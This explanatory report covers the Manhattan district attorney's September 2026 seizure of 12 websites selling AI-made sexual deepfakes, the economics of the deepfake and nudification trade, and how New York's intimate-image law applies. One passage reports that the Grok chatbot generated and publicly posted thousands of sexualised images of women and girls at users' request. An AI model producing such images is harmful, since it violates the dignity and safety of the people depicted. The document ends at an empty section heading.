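# The Manhattan district attorney's seizure of deepfake websites in September 2026

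## What did the Manhattan district attorney announce?

On 14 September 2026, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced that his office had seized the domain names of 12 websites under a court order. According to the office's press release, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), people under investigation had used AI to make sexual images and videos of about 1,200 real people without their consent, and published and sold them on the sites. The office had not charged anyone and did not say who ran the sites.

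### Some terms

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to realistically show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Examples include a fake speech by a president or a fake sex scene with an actress. The Manhattan case concerns sexual deepfakes. Someone can make one from a single photo, even if the person depicted never posed for anything, as Bradbury (2026) notes in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*, an article for the security company Malwarebytes.

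Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means real or fabricated nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, shared without that person's consent. Examples include a real photo that a former boyfriend posts out of spite and a deepfake of a stranger. Bradbury observes that writers increasingly prefer the term to "pornography" when the person shown did not consent. Prosecutors and reporters in this case used both terms.

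Bragg's office seized 12 domain names, which he described to the public as seizing "these websites". A domain name is the readable address of a website, such as example.com. When someone types it into a browser, the internet's naming system translates it into the location of a server, the computer that stores the site's files. The name is separate from the files, and different companies usually manage the two. In a domain seizure, a court orders a change of control over the name. Visitors who type the address then see a law-enforcement notice, but the files can stay where they were. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the office also took the servers.

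A district attorney is a local prosecutor, elected in most American states. New York State has 62, one for each county, and Manhattan is its own county. Bragg prosecutes crimes under New York State law in state courts. United States attorneys, whom the president appoints, prosecute federal crimes. A district attorney also cannot write rules for technology companies.

### The office's account

The Manhattan District Attorney's Office alleges that the people under investigation used AI tools to turn existing photos and videos into realistic sexual images and videos of the individuals shown. It says they then used the 12 websites to distribute and sell this material, along with other, similar nonconsensual intimate imagery. The office did not say how many people it was investigating.

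The office described the sites as specialist businesses that dealt almost exclusively in AI-generated NCII and openly advertised it as deepfake pornography, unlike a social network, where a few such videos may appear among millions of other posts. The people depicted were overwhelmingly women and mostly public figures: actors, politicians, athletes, musicians, campaigners for social justice, and influencers. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, a report for the technology news site 404 Media, mistakenly adds the first ladies of several countries, who are not on the Manhattan office's list. The phrase does appear in a federal announcement about a different seizure in June 2026, and it probably came from there.

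The figure of 1,200 is an approximate count of people, though several news reports gave it as "more than 1,200". The office did not say how many videos there were and said nothing about prices, customers or revenue, so it is hard to tell from the announcement how big these businesses were. A site with one clip of each of a hundred actresses would add as many people to the total as a site with thousands of clips of the same hundred.

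The office also called this the largest known seizure of AI-generated celebrity deepfake websites. That can be true of the number of websites, but not of the number of people depicted. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, announced the June case in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. That case involved only two domains, but French investigators counted 14,000 people in the material, according to SC Media's *U.S. seizes domains used to publish nonconsensual AI-generated nude images*.

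Finally, the office promised to keep monitoring the sites to prevent them from reopening under different domains. Someone who still has a site's files could put it back online by buying a new domain name.

### What Bragg told reporters

Several facts about the case come only from a press conference Bragg held the same day. The investigation began when a survivor reported that images of her were on one of the websites, and Bragg said the office would not have got anywhere without her, as Lane (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, an article for the New York news site Gothamist. Bragg did not say whether she was famous.

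One complaint, then, led to 12 sites and about 1,200 people. How many of the others knew about the videos is anyone's guess. Bragg said that his office had spoken to victims who had no idea that anything could be done, according to Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, a report for the cybersecurity news site The Record. Much of the press conference was accordingly an appeal for more people to come forward. The office asked them to call its Cyber Crime Bureau on 212-335-9600. (The Long Island newspaper Newsday printed the number with one digit different. The office's own version is the one to use.)

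Bragg said very little about the suspects. His office had charged no one, and he would not say whether it would. The police had made no arrests either, O'Keeffe (2026) reports in the Newsday story *Domain names of 12 sites making 'deepfake' pornographic videos of celebrities seized*. The seizures were based on New York's intimate-image law, which makes the offence a misdemeanor punishable by up to one year in jail. Bragg said he was interested in "the infrastructure of crime" and mentioned the people who host the content as a starting point.

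Cole reports that Bragg also declined to say whether the sites had carried images of minors, saying only that the investigation was ongoing. His reply neither confirms nor rules it out. The answer matters because sexual images of children fall under separate criminal laws, with far heavier penalties than the misdemeanor the office relied on.

Bragg said there were "a lot of sites" left, and O'Keeffe reports that Bragg did not know how many. The 12 seized domains are therefore an unknown fraction of the market.

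He also stressed that the problem extends well beyond celebrities. Many of the office's domestic violence cases involve threats to release intimate images, he said, and abusers now use deepfakes in the same way. He told victims that the office could act on an image posted without their consent as long as the website was accessible from Manhattan. Taken literally, that would include almost every public website in the world.

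### The Cyber Crime Bureau

Victims are to call the Cyber Crime Bureau. News 12's *Manhattan DA launches new cybercrime bureau to combat high-tech crimes* (2024) reported its launch on September 12, 2024. The bureau's prosecutors handle computer crimes and ordinary crimes that people commit using computers. Their cases include cryptocurrency theft, hacking, malware, dark-web dealers and SIM-swapping, in which a thief gets a phone company to transfer a victim's number to the thief's own phone. They also handle the use of AI to facilitate crime, which covers deepfake cases.

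The office was investigating cybercrime long before Bragg launched the bureau in 2024. His predecessor, Cyrus Vance Jr., set up a Cybercrime and Identity Theft Bureau in 2010 by enlarging an existing identity theft unit. Many of that unit's prosecutors had already been investigating such crimes, according to the New York Criminal Lawyer Blog's *Manhattan District Attorney Cyrus Vance, Jr. Announces New Bureau* (2010). The office described the 2024 bureau as an evolution of this longstanding practice. The office has technical capacity that few county prosecutors can match. At the launch, Bragg called its ability to trace cryptocurrency payments and examine mobile phones "unique for a local prosecutor's office", as quoted in *Cyber Crime Bureau expands to focus on crypto theft, SIM-swapping, hacking* by the radio station 1010 WINS. In one of the bureau's first cases, investigators followed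 a Bitcoin payment to a dark-web site that sold images of child sexual abuse, identified the man they believed had sent it, and obtained an indictment against him for possessing such images.

The bureau had seized domains before. In September 2025 it took the same number, 12, from five online vendors of stolen credit and debit card data. The office's announcement, which the local blog 100percentbronx reposted as *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of Websites* (2025), described marketplaces with the details of more than one million cards. Customers could filter the cards by bank or location, and on one site they could search for a victim by name.

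In both operations, the office obtained a court order, put a notice on the seized addresses and announced the result while it was still investigating the people behind them. Both times it chose sites that, by its account, had almost no lawful content: the card shops sold only stolen information, and the deepfake sites sold almost nothing but NCII. O'Keeffe reports that a year after the card shops were seized, Bragg said his office was still investigating them, so arrests in the deepfake case may not come quickly.

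### Was it an "AI crackdown"?

The phrase "AI crackdown" comes from a CBS News New York headline, *Manhattan district attorney announces AI crackdown with seizure of deepfake websites*. The page also links to a video about whether the federal government will step in to oversee AI development, so a reader could easily conclude that Bragg had moved against the AI industry. The local Fox station used a similar headline, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn websites in historic AI takedown* (Formoso, 2026). The headline from Bragg's office was duller and more accurate, and referred to illegal websites selling AI-generated deepfakes.

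Bragg's action targeted people who publish and sell deepfakes. His office named no AI developer as a target and did not identify the software, which the release calls only AI "image and video creation tools." Bradbury writes that at least one of the seized sites let visitors create their own deepfakes, and Greig describes the sites in general this way. If that is right, the office cut off an address where people could use such a tool, but it did so as part of a case about distributing images. It has not publicly addressed whoever built the underlying model.

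Bragg said that his office would not stand by while businesses profit from non-consensual sexual images, "AI-generated or not", so he did not treat AI as central to the offence. Greig's report also mentions the European Commission's inquiry into the social media platform X, which the Commission opened after someone used X's own AI tool, Grok, to create sexual images of a minor. That inquiry is directed at the company that offers the tool, while Bragg's case is ordinary criminal enforcement against people who allegedly used AI, which is also how the Cyber Crime Bureau's remit describes its work.

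### What is not public

The most important missing document is the court order. Neither the office's announcement nor the press reports name the court or the judge, or give the date of the order. The office announced the seizure on 14 September, but it may have happened earlier. Without the order, nobody outside the case can check what evidence the judge saw or which legal power the judge relied on to transfer the domain names.

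There is no public list of all 12 domains. Greig writes that the office did not release the names, while Lane and O'Keeffe both report three that Bragg gave as examples of how openly the sites advertised their contents. These accounts can both be true if Greig meant the full list. The office may have had a good reason to withhold it, since a list of deepfake sites also helps people who want to find their successors. But without the list, outsiders cannot easily check whether the office keeps its promise to stop these particular sites from coming back.

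The office also has not said who the operators are or how many operators the 12 sites had. The number of sites does not establish the number of operators, since the 12 domains in the stolen-card case belonged to five vendors. The country the operators work from is also unknown. If they are outside the United States, a Manhattan prosecutor who wants to put them on trial will need a foreign government's help. The office has not identified the companies that hosted the files or processed the payments.

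News searches in early December 2026 found no charge, arrest or further announcement in the case. Someone may still have been charged, because a New York court can keep an indictment under seal until police arrest the defendant.

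## What were these websites, and how does the trade in sexual deepfakes work?

The 12 addresses now show a law-enforcement notice, so the best descriptions of the sites come from the prosecutors and the few reporters who questioned them. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office describes the sites as devoted almost entirely to AI-made NCII, and mentions "content creators who use these websites to sell their NCII videos". This suggests that the sites were at least partly marketplaces, where the people who made the videos could be different from those who ran the sites. The office has not said how they split the money, or whether some people did both jobs.

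### Did the sites make the videos or sell them?

News reports disagree about the websites' role in making the deepfakes. Greig writes that the sites let users create the images. Lane writes that the sites used AI tools to turn photos into sexual images, and the headline on O'Keeffe's story describes the sites as "making" the videos. The district attorney's office instead says in its release that people under investigation made the videos with AI tools, then used the websites to publish and sell them.

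The release is the better source because it comes from the investigators and describes the two steps separately. The confusion may have started with Bragg, who spoke of victims' likenesses being "turned into illegal pornography on 12 different websites", which a listener could easily take to mean that the deepfakes were made on the websites. Bradbury's narrower claim, that at least one of the sites let visitors make their own deepfakes, could still be true, since a site that sells videos can also offer a tool for making them.

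New York's intimate-image law punishes people for spreading an image, so it fits a site that publishes videos much more easily than a nudification tool, which turns an ordinary photo into a fake nude for one customer and publishes nothing. The two businesses also tend to have different victims. A site that sells finished videos needs subjects whom many strangers will pay to see, mostly famous women. A nudification tool needs only one customer per victim, such as someone with a grudge against a classmate and a photo of them. Closing a video site removes existing videos from one address, while closing a nudification tool removes one way of making new fakes.

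### From face-swapping to generators

Early sexual deepfakes were mostly face swaps. Software was trained on many pictures of a person's face until it could draw that face from different angles and with different expressions. It then drew the face over a performer's in an existing pornographic video, frame by frame. The performer, whose body remained in the video, had usually not agreed to this use either. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, trace the practice to December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of fake nude images of famous women this way.

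Making a convincing deepfake was hard. Experienced users of MrDeepFakes, once the largest marketplace for sexual deepfakes, told beginners to collect at least 3,000 images of the person's face, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024). Beginners also needed a powerful graphics card and the patience to learn difficult software. Actresses were convenient subjects partly because so much footage of them exists.

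Image generators removed much of this work. Developers train a generator on an enormous collection of captioned pictures. It can then produce new pictures from a description, without an existing scene to paste a face into. People can adapt a general model to one person's likeness using a handful of photos and share the adapted version, and each downloaded copy can produce any number of images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 such models available for download, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022.

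Nudification tools automate even this step, so the user only has to upload a photo. The software has no information about the body under the clothes, so it generates a plausible one. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) dates the change to 2023, when an internet connection and a single photo became enough to target any woman. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reported that by June 2025 a growing number of these tools could turn one photo into a short explicit video.

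The sellers on the 12 sites may not have used the newest methods. The office's release mentions both "pre-existing photos and videos" and AI image and video tools, which is consistent with face-swapping, generation or both.

### The largest former marketplace

MrDeepFakes, which closed in May 2025, is the best-documented site that published and sold celebrity deepfakes. It combined a free video site that anyone could browse with a forum where members asked for videos, offered their services and taught each other how to make them.

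Han and colleagues automatically collected the site's public pages in October and November 2023. They recorded titles, view counts, tags, user profiles and forum posts, but downloaded no videos and did not speak to members. They found 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion total views. Over 90 percent of the videos named the people they depicted, 3,803 individuals in all. The researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, who together accounted for over 95 percent of the videos. Of these people, 95.3 percent were women, more than half were actors, and just over a third were American.

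Each of the ten most targeted celebrities appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while over 40 percent of the people depicted appeared in only one. MrDeepFakes had about 11 videos for each person it depicted. At that rate, the Manhattan figure of 1,200 people would imply 13,000 or 14,000 videos on the 12 seized sites. That estimate is uncertain because a few heavily targeted celebrities can greatly change the average.

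The site claimed to allow only deepfakes of celebrities, whom it defined partly by their social media following. But 271 of the 1,942 people fell far below its thresholds, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of them. Two users had posted over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters who had little or no following.

Members had posted 830 paid requests for custom videos. Most price negotiations were private, but Han and colleagues found 58 posts that included a price. Sellers advertised an average price of $87.50, and about a third of the quotes were for $100 or more. The cheapest offer was $1 for a one-minute video. The paper gives $1,500 as the top of the range, but that was a moderator's estimate of what a film effects professional would charge for a scene that AI could not handle.

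These figures cover only the public part of one site in 2023. They exclude private sales, and the prices predate much of the fall in the cost of making such videos.

### From the photo to the viewer

Ding and colleagues sort the technology behind sexual deepfakes into 11 categories, from training data to payment processors. The trade is easier to follow step by step, from a photo to the person who watches the result.

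Most of the source material for sexual deepfakes is public and comes from films, interviews, press pictures and social media accounts. MrDeepFakes members mostly shared collections of celebrity faces for free, and asked for money in only two of 711 threads about sharing them. Some buyers supplied pictures themselves. In about 12 percent of the paid requests that Han and colleagues read closely, buyers offered creators access to private or specially collected material.

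People who make sexual deepfakes can run free software at home or pay a website to do the work. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of 181 websites by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research charity, found that they typically give away one to five images, then charge 10 to 50 cents for each additional image or $10 to $20 a month. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudification sites and found that five let their highest-paying customers connect other software to the service, so a customer could offer the same tool under a new name on a new website.

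MrDeepFakes had about 611,000 forum profiles, but 657 users had uploaded over 95 percent of its videos. The site gave some creators a "verified" badge after they showed that they made their own material, and only these creators could sell downloads. If the 12 seized sites worked similarly, far fewer people could have made their videos than appear in them.

Buyers who could not find the video they wanted could commission one. About 95 percent of paid requests on MrDeepFakes received a reply, with a median wait of 16 hours, and one seller answered 531 requests. Some buyers wrote about desire and others about putting a woman in her place, including one who wanted a video of a woman whose ego he thought needed humbling.

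Similar orders appear on a site where people share AI models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 289 requests there for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Most did not ask for anything explicit, so the count measures demand for women's likenesses rather than for pornography. But a buyer who receives a model of someone's face can then use it for other purposes, including pornography.

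A deepfake website hosts videos or links to them, and gives sellers a place to advertise. On MrDeepFakes, free clips often advertised paid ones. A quarter of the site's video descriptions invited viewers to get in touch, and 35 percent contained links to other sites, about half of them to payment or subscription pages.

The sites rent ordinary internet services. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos reviewed 85 nudification sites for Indicator in July 2025 and found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Of the 181 sites in the later survey, 104 used Cloudflare, and about 36 percent had domain names from a single registrar. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue adds that nothing suggests these companies know what their customers are doing.

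It also examined 28 of the busier sites closely and found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator, based on clues such as identical site icons. As with the stolen-card shops, one business can use several domains.

MrDeepFakes sold its own tokens for Bitcoin, and a video download cost between $2 and $32 in tokens. Researchers found 292 Bitcoin addresses that uploaders had listed for donations. A fifth of these had received at least $1,000, though nobody can tell how much of that money was for deepfakes.

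Nudification sites often display card company logos, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that some "pay by card" buttons led to a cryptocurrency intermediary, which makes it harder for the card companies to notice what they are helping to sell. People who publish adapted image models use simpler methods to collect money. *Monet* (2026), a study of open image models tailored for harmful uses, found developers putting donation links in their model descriptions or sending visitors to pages where they could buy access or subscribe.

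**Search and advertising.** Many viewers find these sites by searching for a person's name. Ding and colleagues cite the independent researcher Genevieve Oh, who ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures. When she added "deepfake" to the name, the first page of results included a deepfake pornography site 99.69 percent of the time. Celebrity sites therefore rely on the names of the people they depict for much of their marketing.

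Sellers of nudification tools have a harder time attracting customers, since most potential customers are not looking for a particular video. They pay commissions of up to 50 percent to people who send them customers, according to a July 2025 article from USENIX, an association of computing researchers. Many of these promoters are ordinary forum members. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI images and found that 8.9 percent of their 17,386 users had mentioned at least one commercial nudification app, often alongside a referral code.

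Others automate their advertising. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), a report for the social media analysis company Graphika, describes a network of about 45,000 probably fake accounts on X that posted advertisements for one tool more than 74,000 times in 11 months. Promoters also planted advertising documents on the websites of universities and state agencies, including agencies in New York, because search engines treat those addresses as reliable. The X posts that Patane examined closely got almost no response, so the volume of advertising is a poor measure of how many customers it brings in.

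Most viewers never pay. The median video on MrDeepFakes had 14,300 views, while the whole site had 830 paid requests in five years. Viewers who don't pay still matter to the business because they attract creators, and a few of them become buyers.

One company can provide several of these links at once. From December 2025, the chatbot Grok generated thousands of sexualised images of women and girls at the request of X users and posted them publicly in its replies, on a network that already had an audience. Ding and colleagues note that after X limited the chatbot to paying subscribers in January 2026, journalists found that free users could still use the same image-making features through Grok's website and mobile app.

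### How big is the trade?

There is no good estimate for sites like the 12 that the Manhattan district attorney seized. Researchers have mostly measured nudification tools, and their numbers vary widely depending on what they count.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed 181 sites, which together had an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Graphika had found 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. The institute concludes that the market appears to have grown, which is plausible, but its survey covers over five times as many sites. Adding up the sites' visitors also counts a person once for each site they visit.

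The gap is wider among the leading sites. The ten busiest in the institute's survey received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator tracked ten of the top nudification sites and found just over 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4 percent in six months. The institute's figure is probably higher because it included face-swappers, photo editors and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards against abuse. Many of their visitors may have wanted something harmless. Indicator's figure is closer to the traffic of sites built to undress people in images, and its slow growth suggests that the trade was holding steady.

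The trade's income is even harder to estimate. Ding and colleagues cite an Indicator estimate of more than $36 million for the nudification economy. They also cite the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which in 2026 found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos. These apps had over 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, though the revenue figure covers everything people paid for in the apps, not just undressing photos. One nudification service claims to have paid its promoters $2.6 million. Patane could not verify that figure, and the service has a reason to exaggerate because it uses the claim to recruit new promoters.

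MrDeepFakes was not the only large site that published finished deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied an unnamed general pornography forum with a section for fakes of well-known people. That section had 104,418 posts from 12,151 contributors, compared with 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors at MrDeepFakes. The comparison is rough, because a forum post may contain a single still image, but it does show that much of the supply is on larger sites that also carry other pornography, rather than on specialist sites like those Bragg's office seized. Some of the trade is hidden from public view. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) followed links from a public message board and found signs that people were moving to more private groups.

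### Who is depicted?

Almost all of the people targeted are women. *Deepfakes on Demand* examined over 2,000 of the downloadable likeness models and found that 96 percent targeted women. Nineteen of the 20 nudification sites that Gibson and colleagues studied specialised in undressing women. This bias is partly built into the software. For example, an undressing app from 2019 could not produce images of men because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found deepfakes of 26 members of Congress on 11 sites, and 25 of the 26 were women.

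A woman no longer has to be well known to become a target. The models in *Deepfakes on Demand* depicted people ranging from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected online posts about sexual deepfakes in the winter of 2025–26, it found 45 that named "my girlfriend" as the person to undress and 30 that named "my ex". Those are small numbers in a sample of nearly 110,000 posts, but few people announce such a plan in public, and someone with a nudification tool doesn't need to ask a forum for help. The threats Bragg described in domestic violence cases belong to this part of the trade. An abuser can make the image himself for less than a dollar and send it straight to the people his victim knows, without using a site like the 12 that Bragg's office seized.

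## What crime did the sites allegedly commit, and who could be charged?

When reporters asked Bragg which law his office was using, he pointed to New York's 2023 legislation on sexual deepfakes, Cole reports, which amended the state's intimate-image law, section 245.15 of the Penal Law. That law fits people who upload and sell deepfakes fairly well, but prosecutors must prove an intent to harm someone, and a seller can reply that he only wanted money. Prosecutors would have a harder time using it against people who host other people's videos, because a federal law, Section 230, shields online services from most state liability for content that others supply.

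### From revenge porn to deepfakes

In 2014 a Manhattan judge, Steven Statsinger, ruled on the case of a man accused of posting nude photos of his girlfriend on Twitter and sending them to her employer and her sister. In a decision on the New York Courts website, Statsinger called the conduct "reprehensible" but found that it violated none of the laws prosecutors had cited. He thought this was the first time a New York court had considered criminal charges over what people had begun to call revenge porn.

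The legislature created the missing crime in 2019. New York was the 42nd state to do so, according to a State Senate announcement. The drafts collected in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1719C* (2019) required intent to cause "material harm" until the sponsors cut "material" from the last one. Every draft covered only images "taken" when the person shown could reasonably expect privacy. That wording fits a photo sent to a boyfriend but not a deepfake, which nobody takes and whose subject may not know it exists.

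The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1042A* (2023), dropped this requirement and added images "created or altered by digitization". Prosecutors must now show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person depicted did not consent. FindLaw dates the change to 28 November 2023, so someone who posted a deepfake and took it down before then cannot be charged under this law. The sponsors kept the separate requirement of intent to harm, which legislators had originally written with vengeful former partners in mind.

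### What prosecutors would have to prove

Suppose a man makes a face-swapped sex video of a well-known actress. He posts a free clip under her name on a site like the 12 that Bragg's office seized, and charges $20 for the full version. He has never met her and has nothing against her. Under the current text, in the New York State Senate's *Unlawful dissemination or publication of an intimate image*, a prosecutor would have to prove that:

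1. he intentionally disseminated or published a still or video image;
2. it depicts her with an intimate part exposed, or engaging in sexual conduct with another person;
3. viewers could reasonably identify her from the image or from information displayed with it;
4. he knew or reasonably should have known that she did not consent; and
5. he intended to harm the emotional, financial or physical welfare of another person.

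Publication is easy to show. The intimate-image law uses the definitions in the state's rules on secret filming, which appear in FindLaw's *Unlawful surveillance; definitions*. Disseminating an image means giving or sending it to another person by any means, so one recipient is enough. Publishing includes posting or advertising an image, or allowing access to it, so that the public can see it. The seller published the free clip, and he disseminates an image each time a customer buys the full video or a custom one.

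It can be harder to prove who did the publishing. In *People v Ramos (Tomas)* (2025), the Appellate Term, Second Department, threw out a Brooklyn man's jury conviction. The complaint alleged that he had recorded a sexual video of himself and the complainant and that she had later seen it, but it alleged nothing that linked him to the video's distribution. Similarly, a username on a deepfake site doesn't show who posted the material unless payment or login records connect it to a person.

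Identifying the person depicted should rarely be a problem with celebrity deepfakes, because the seller usually uses the celebrity's name to attract customers. New York courts have also accepted much less than a name. In *People v Christopher H* (2025), in the District Court of Nassau County, a husband was accused of texting his wife's relatives screenshots of her having sex with another man. He argued that no face was visible. The judge replied that the law does not require a visible face, that the relatives could recognise the bedroom and the laptop in the pictures, and that the husband's angry message about his own bed helped to identify her.

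The sites' openness also makes the lack of consent easier to prove. The standard is what the seller "reasonably should have known", so he cannot avoid liability just by not asking whether the person consented. A seller of a video labelled as a deepfake of a film star would struggle to explain why he thought she had agreed to it.

### Does wanting money count as wanting to harm?

Intent is the weakest point in a case against the seller. Under the New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states* (2014), a person intends a result when causing it is his "conscious objective". Acting "knowingly" requires only awareness, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 15.05*. The seller may have been aware that the video would distress the actress, but he can still say that his objective was the $20 and that he would have been just as happy if she had never found out.

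Prosecutors can answer that a person can have two objectives at once, and that the intimate-image law doesn't require harm to be the main one. Because confessions of intent are rare, juries can infer intent from a person's conduct and the circumstances. They may also infer that people intend the natural consequences of their acts. The husband in *Christopher H* said he had shared the screenshots only to explain why he wanted a separation. The judge found that plausible, but she also found the prosecutors' explanation plausible because the wife said he had threatened beforehand to send the images to her family and friends. The judge left the question for trial.

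A seller's own words could also help prove that he meant to harm the woman depicted. The website that federal authorities seized in June 2026 let visitors browse by tags such as "degradation" and "slave", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. Someone who tags a video that way, or accepts a commission from a buyer who wants a woman humiliated, will have trouble claiming that he cared only about making money. Prosecutors could also argue that he meant to harm her financially by selling her likeness without paying her. That theory is untested, and it would be much stronger if she licensed her likeness for a living.

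Two rulings from the city's criminal court help the seller. In *People v Beausejour* (2024), a Brooklyn man allegedly texted a woman sexual pictures of the two of them. The judge held that disseminating an image is not enough without facts that show an intent to harm. She relied on a 2019 Assembly memorandum about people who damage a partner's reputation by posting her photos online. The case differs greatly from one about a deepfake marketplace, because the only person who received the pictures was the woman in them.

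The other ruling is more awkward for Bragg, because his own office lost. In *People v Prandoni* (2026), heard in the Criminal Court of the City of New York, someone had emailed at least 50 people a nine-page memorandum with intimate images of a woman who had an order of protection against the defendant. Bragg's office charged the defendant under a city ordinance that similarly requires an intent to cause harm. The judge dismissed the case, partly because nothing in the complaint suggested such an intent. She also found that the complaint did not allege that any recipient could identify the woman, and did not adequately connect the defendant to the email account.

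*Prandoni* is about what the prosecutors wrote in their complaint, and a more careful one might have survived. It is also an unpublished trial court decision, which other judges need not follow. But if a mass email of a woman's nude photos is not enough on its own, a $20 video probably isn't either.

A defence lawyer would also argue that legislators knew how to write a law against selling intimate images and did not write one in section 245.15. The definitions that section borrows include one for "sell", but the legislature left the word out of the section itself. A separate felony punishes people who sell secretly filmed intimate images, and it does not require an intent to harm.

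*Christopher H*, *Beausejour*, *Prandoni* and *Ramos* all concern real images, and none involved a sale, so none settles the question. Under the current wording, a profit motive alone should not be enough. A jury could still convict a seller if the prosecution had evidence of malice, or if the jurors did not believe he was indifferent to the harm. But a seller who acted only for money, who may be the typical seller, has a serious defence.

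### Does "digitization" cover a wholly generated image?

The law defines digitization as altering an image "in a realistic manner" using images of another person or computer-generated images. This definition best fits a nudification tool, because the tool alters a photo of the woman herself. It also fits the seller's face-swapped video, but less closely, because he altered a performer's video by adding a computer-generated image of the actress's face.

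An image generator may create a picture without altering an existing one. Someone may have used the actress's photos to adapt the model to her likeness, but the picture was not made from any particular photo. A defendant could argue that the law did not apply because he had altered no image.

I think he would probably lose.

The law covers images "created or altered" by digitization, and "created" would add nothing if it covered only alterations. The law also applies to any still or video image "depicting" a person, with digitized images as just one example. New York courts do not have to read criminal laws as narrowly as possible, because the Penal Law requires them to follow the "fair import" of its terms.

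The Manhattan District Attorney's Office may be able to avoid the argument because it alleges that the suspects worked from existing photos and videos, which is alteration. If some of the 1,200 people appear only in wholly generated videos, the cases involving them would be weaker.

The law defines an intimate part as the naked genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple "of the person". A defendant could also argue that a deepfake doesn't show the victim's intimate parts, because the body belongs to a performer or to nobody. A court is unlikely to accept this argument, because that reading would exclude most of the images that the legislature amended the law to cover.

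### Exceptions and punishment

The law does not apply to people who report unlawful conduct, or to images that people share in the ordinary course of police work, legal proceedings or medical treatment. Two other exceptions are more relevant to celebrity deepfakes.

One exception covers images "involving voluntary exposure in a public or commercial setting". Someone who reposts a real nude scene from a film can rely on it. The seller might also try to, since the performer whose body he used had undressed voluntarily for a commercial video, but the deepfake depicts the actress, who had not.

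The other exception covers images published for "a legitimate public purpose". Some of the people depicted on the 12 sites are politicians, so a defendant might call a video political satire. That argument would be difficult for someone who advertised the video as pornography and charged for it.

The crime is a class A misdemeanor with a maximum jail term of 364 days, not the one year that Lane and O'Keeffe both give. The state's sentencing rules, reproduced on FindLaw, set that limit and add that "one year" in any other misdemeanor provision means 364 days. The 364-day limit took effect on 12 April 2019, according to FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Jamari Williams*. A law firm's page, *Unlawful dissemination or publication of an intimate image*, gives the correct jail term but still has the pre-2023 version of the crime.

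Legislators removed the day largely to protect immigrants, because some deportation rules depend on whether a crime carries a possible sentence of a year or more. The change could also matter if the sites' operators live abroad, because American extradition treaties commonly cover only offences punishable by at least a year in prison. A charge under the intimate-image law alone may not be enough to extradite them.

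Charging a separate count for each victim would not add much jail time, because New York generally limits consecutive misdemeanor sentences to two years in total when the defendant serves them in one institution. A fine might worry a successful seller more, since a court can set it at up to twice what he gained from the crime.

Prosecutors normally have two years to start a misdemeanor case, though this period can be paused for up to five years while the suspect is outside the state or cannot be found.

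### The bill that would remove the intent requirement

The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 7855-A* (2025) would resolve the profit question by replacing the present crime with three degrees of offence. The lowest would still be a misdemeanor, but prosecutors would no longer have to prove intent to harm. The offence would become a felony if an adult acted either to cause harm or "to secure pecuniary gain". A seller's best defence, that he did it for the money, would then amount to admitting the felony.

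The highest degree would apply when the offender also targeted the victim because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Almost everyone depicted in sexual deepfakes is a woman, so prosecutors might try to bring this charge often, but they would have to prove that the offender chose a particular victim because of her gender.

The bill would also give prosecutors at least five years to bring a case, and let them bring it in the county where the victim lives. Bragg's office now relies on a site being accessible from Manhattan. Several images of the same person would count as one offence if the defendant released them in a single act. The definition of digitization would stay the same, so the argument about wholly generated images would still apply.

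A defence lawyer could cite the bill as evidence that the current law does not cover profit. But courts tend to give unpassed bills little weight, since their sponsors may only want to clarify existing law.

The Senate passed its version in June 2025 and again on 11 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07202* (2025). The Assembly had not voted on it by mid-June 2026. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A07855* (2025) showed no action after the bill went to committee, and Legilist's *S 7202* listed the Senate version as in committee too. If the bill does not pass before the two-year session ends at the end of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

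A different bill deals with threats to share intimate images. The intimate-image law does not cover these threats until someone carries them out. *A Continuing Threat* (Martinez, 2025) announced that the Senate approved the bill on 24 April 2025. *Beausejour* shows why prosecutors might want it. The defendant allegedly threatened to send the pictures to all of the woman's followers if she continued to "refuse" him. The judge dismissed the coercion charge because the complaint did not make clear what he wanted her to do, or allege that she had done it.

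### How the federal crime differs

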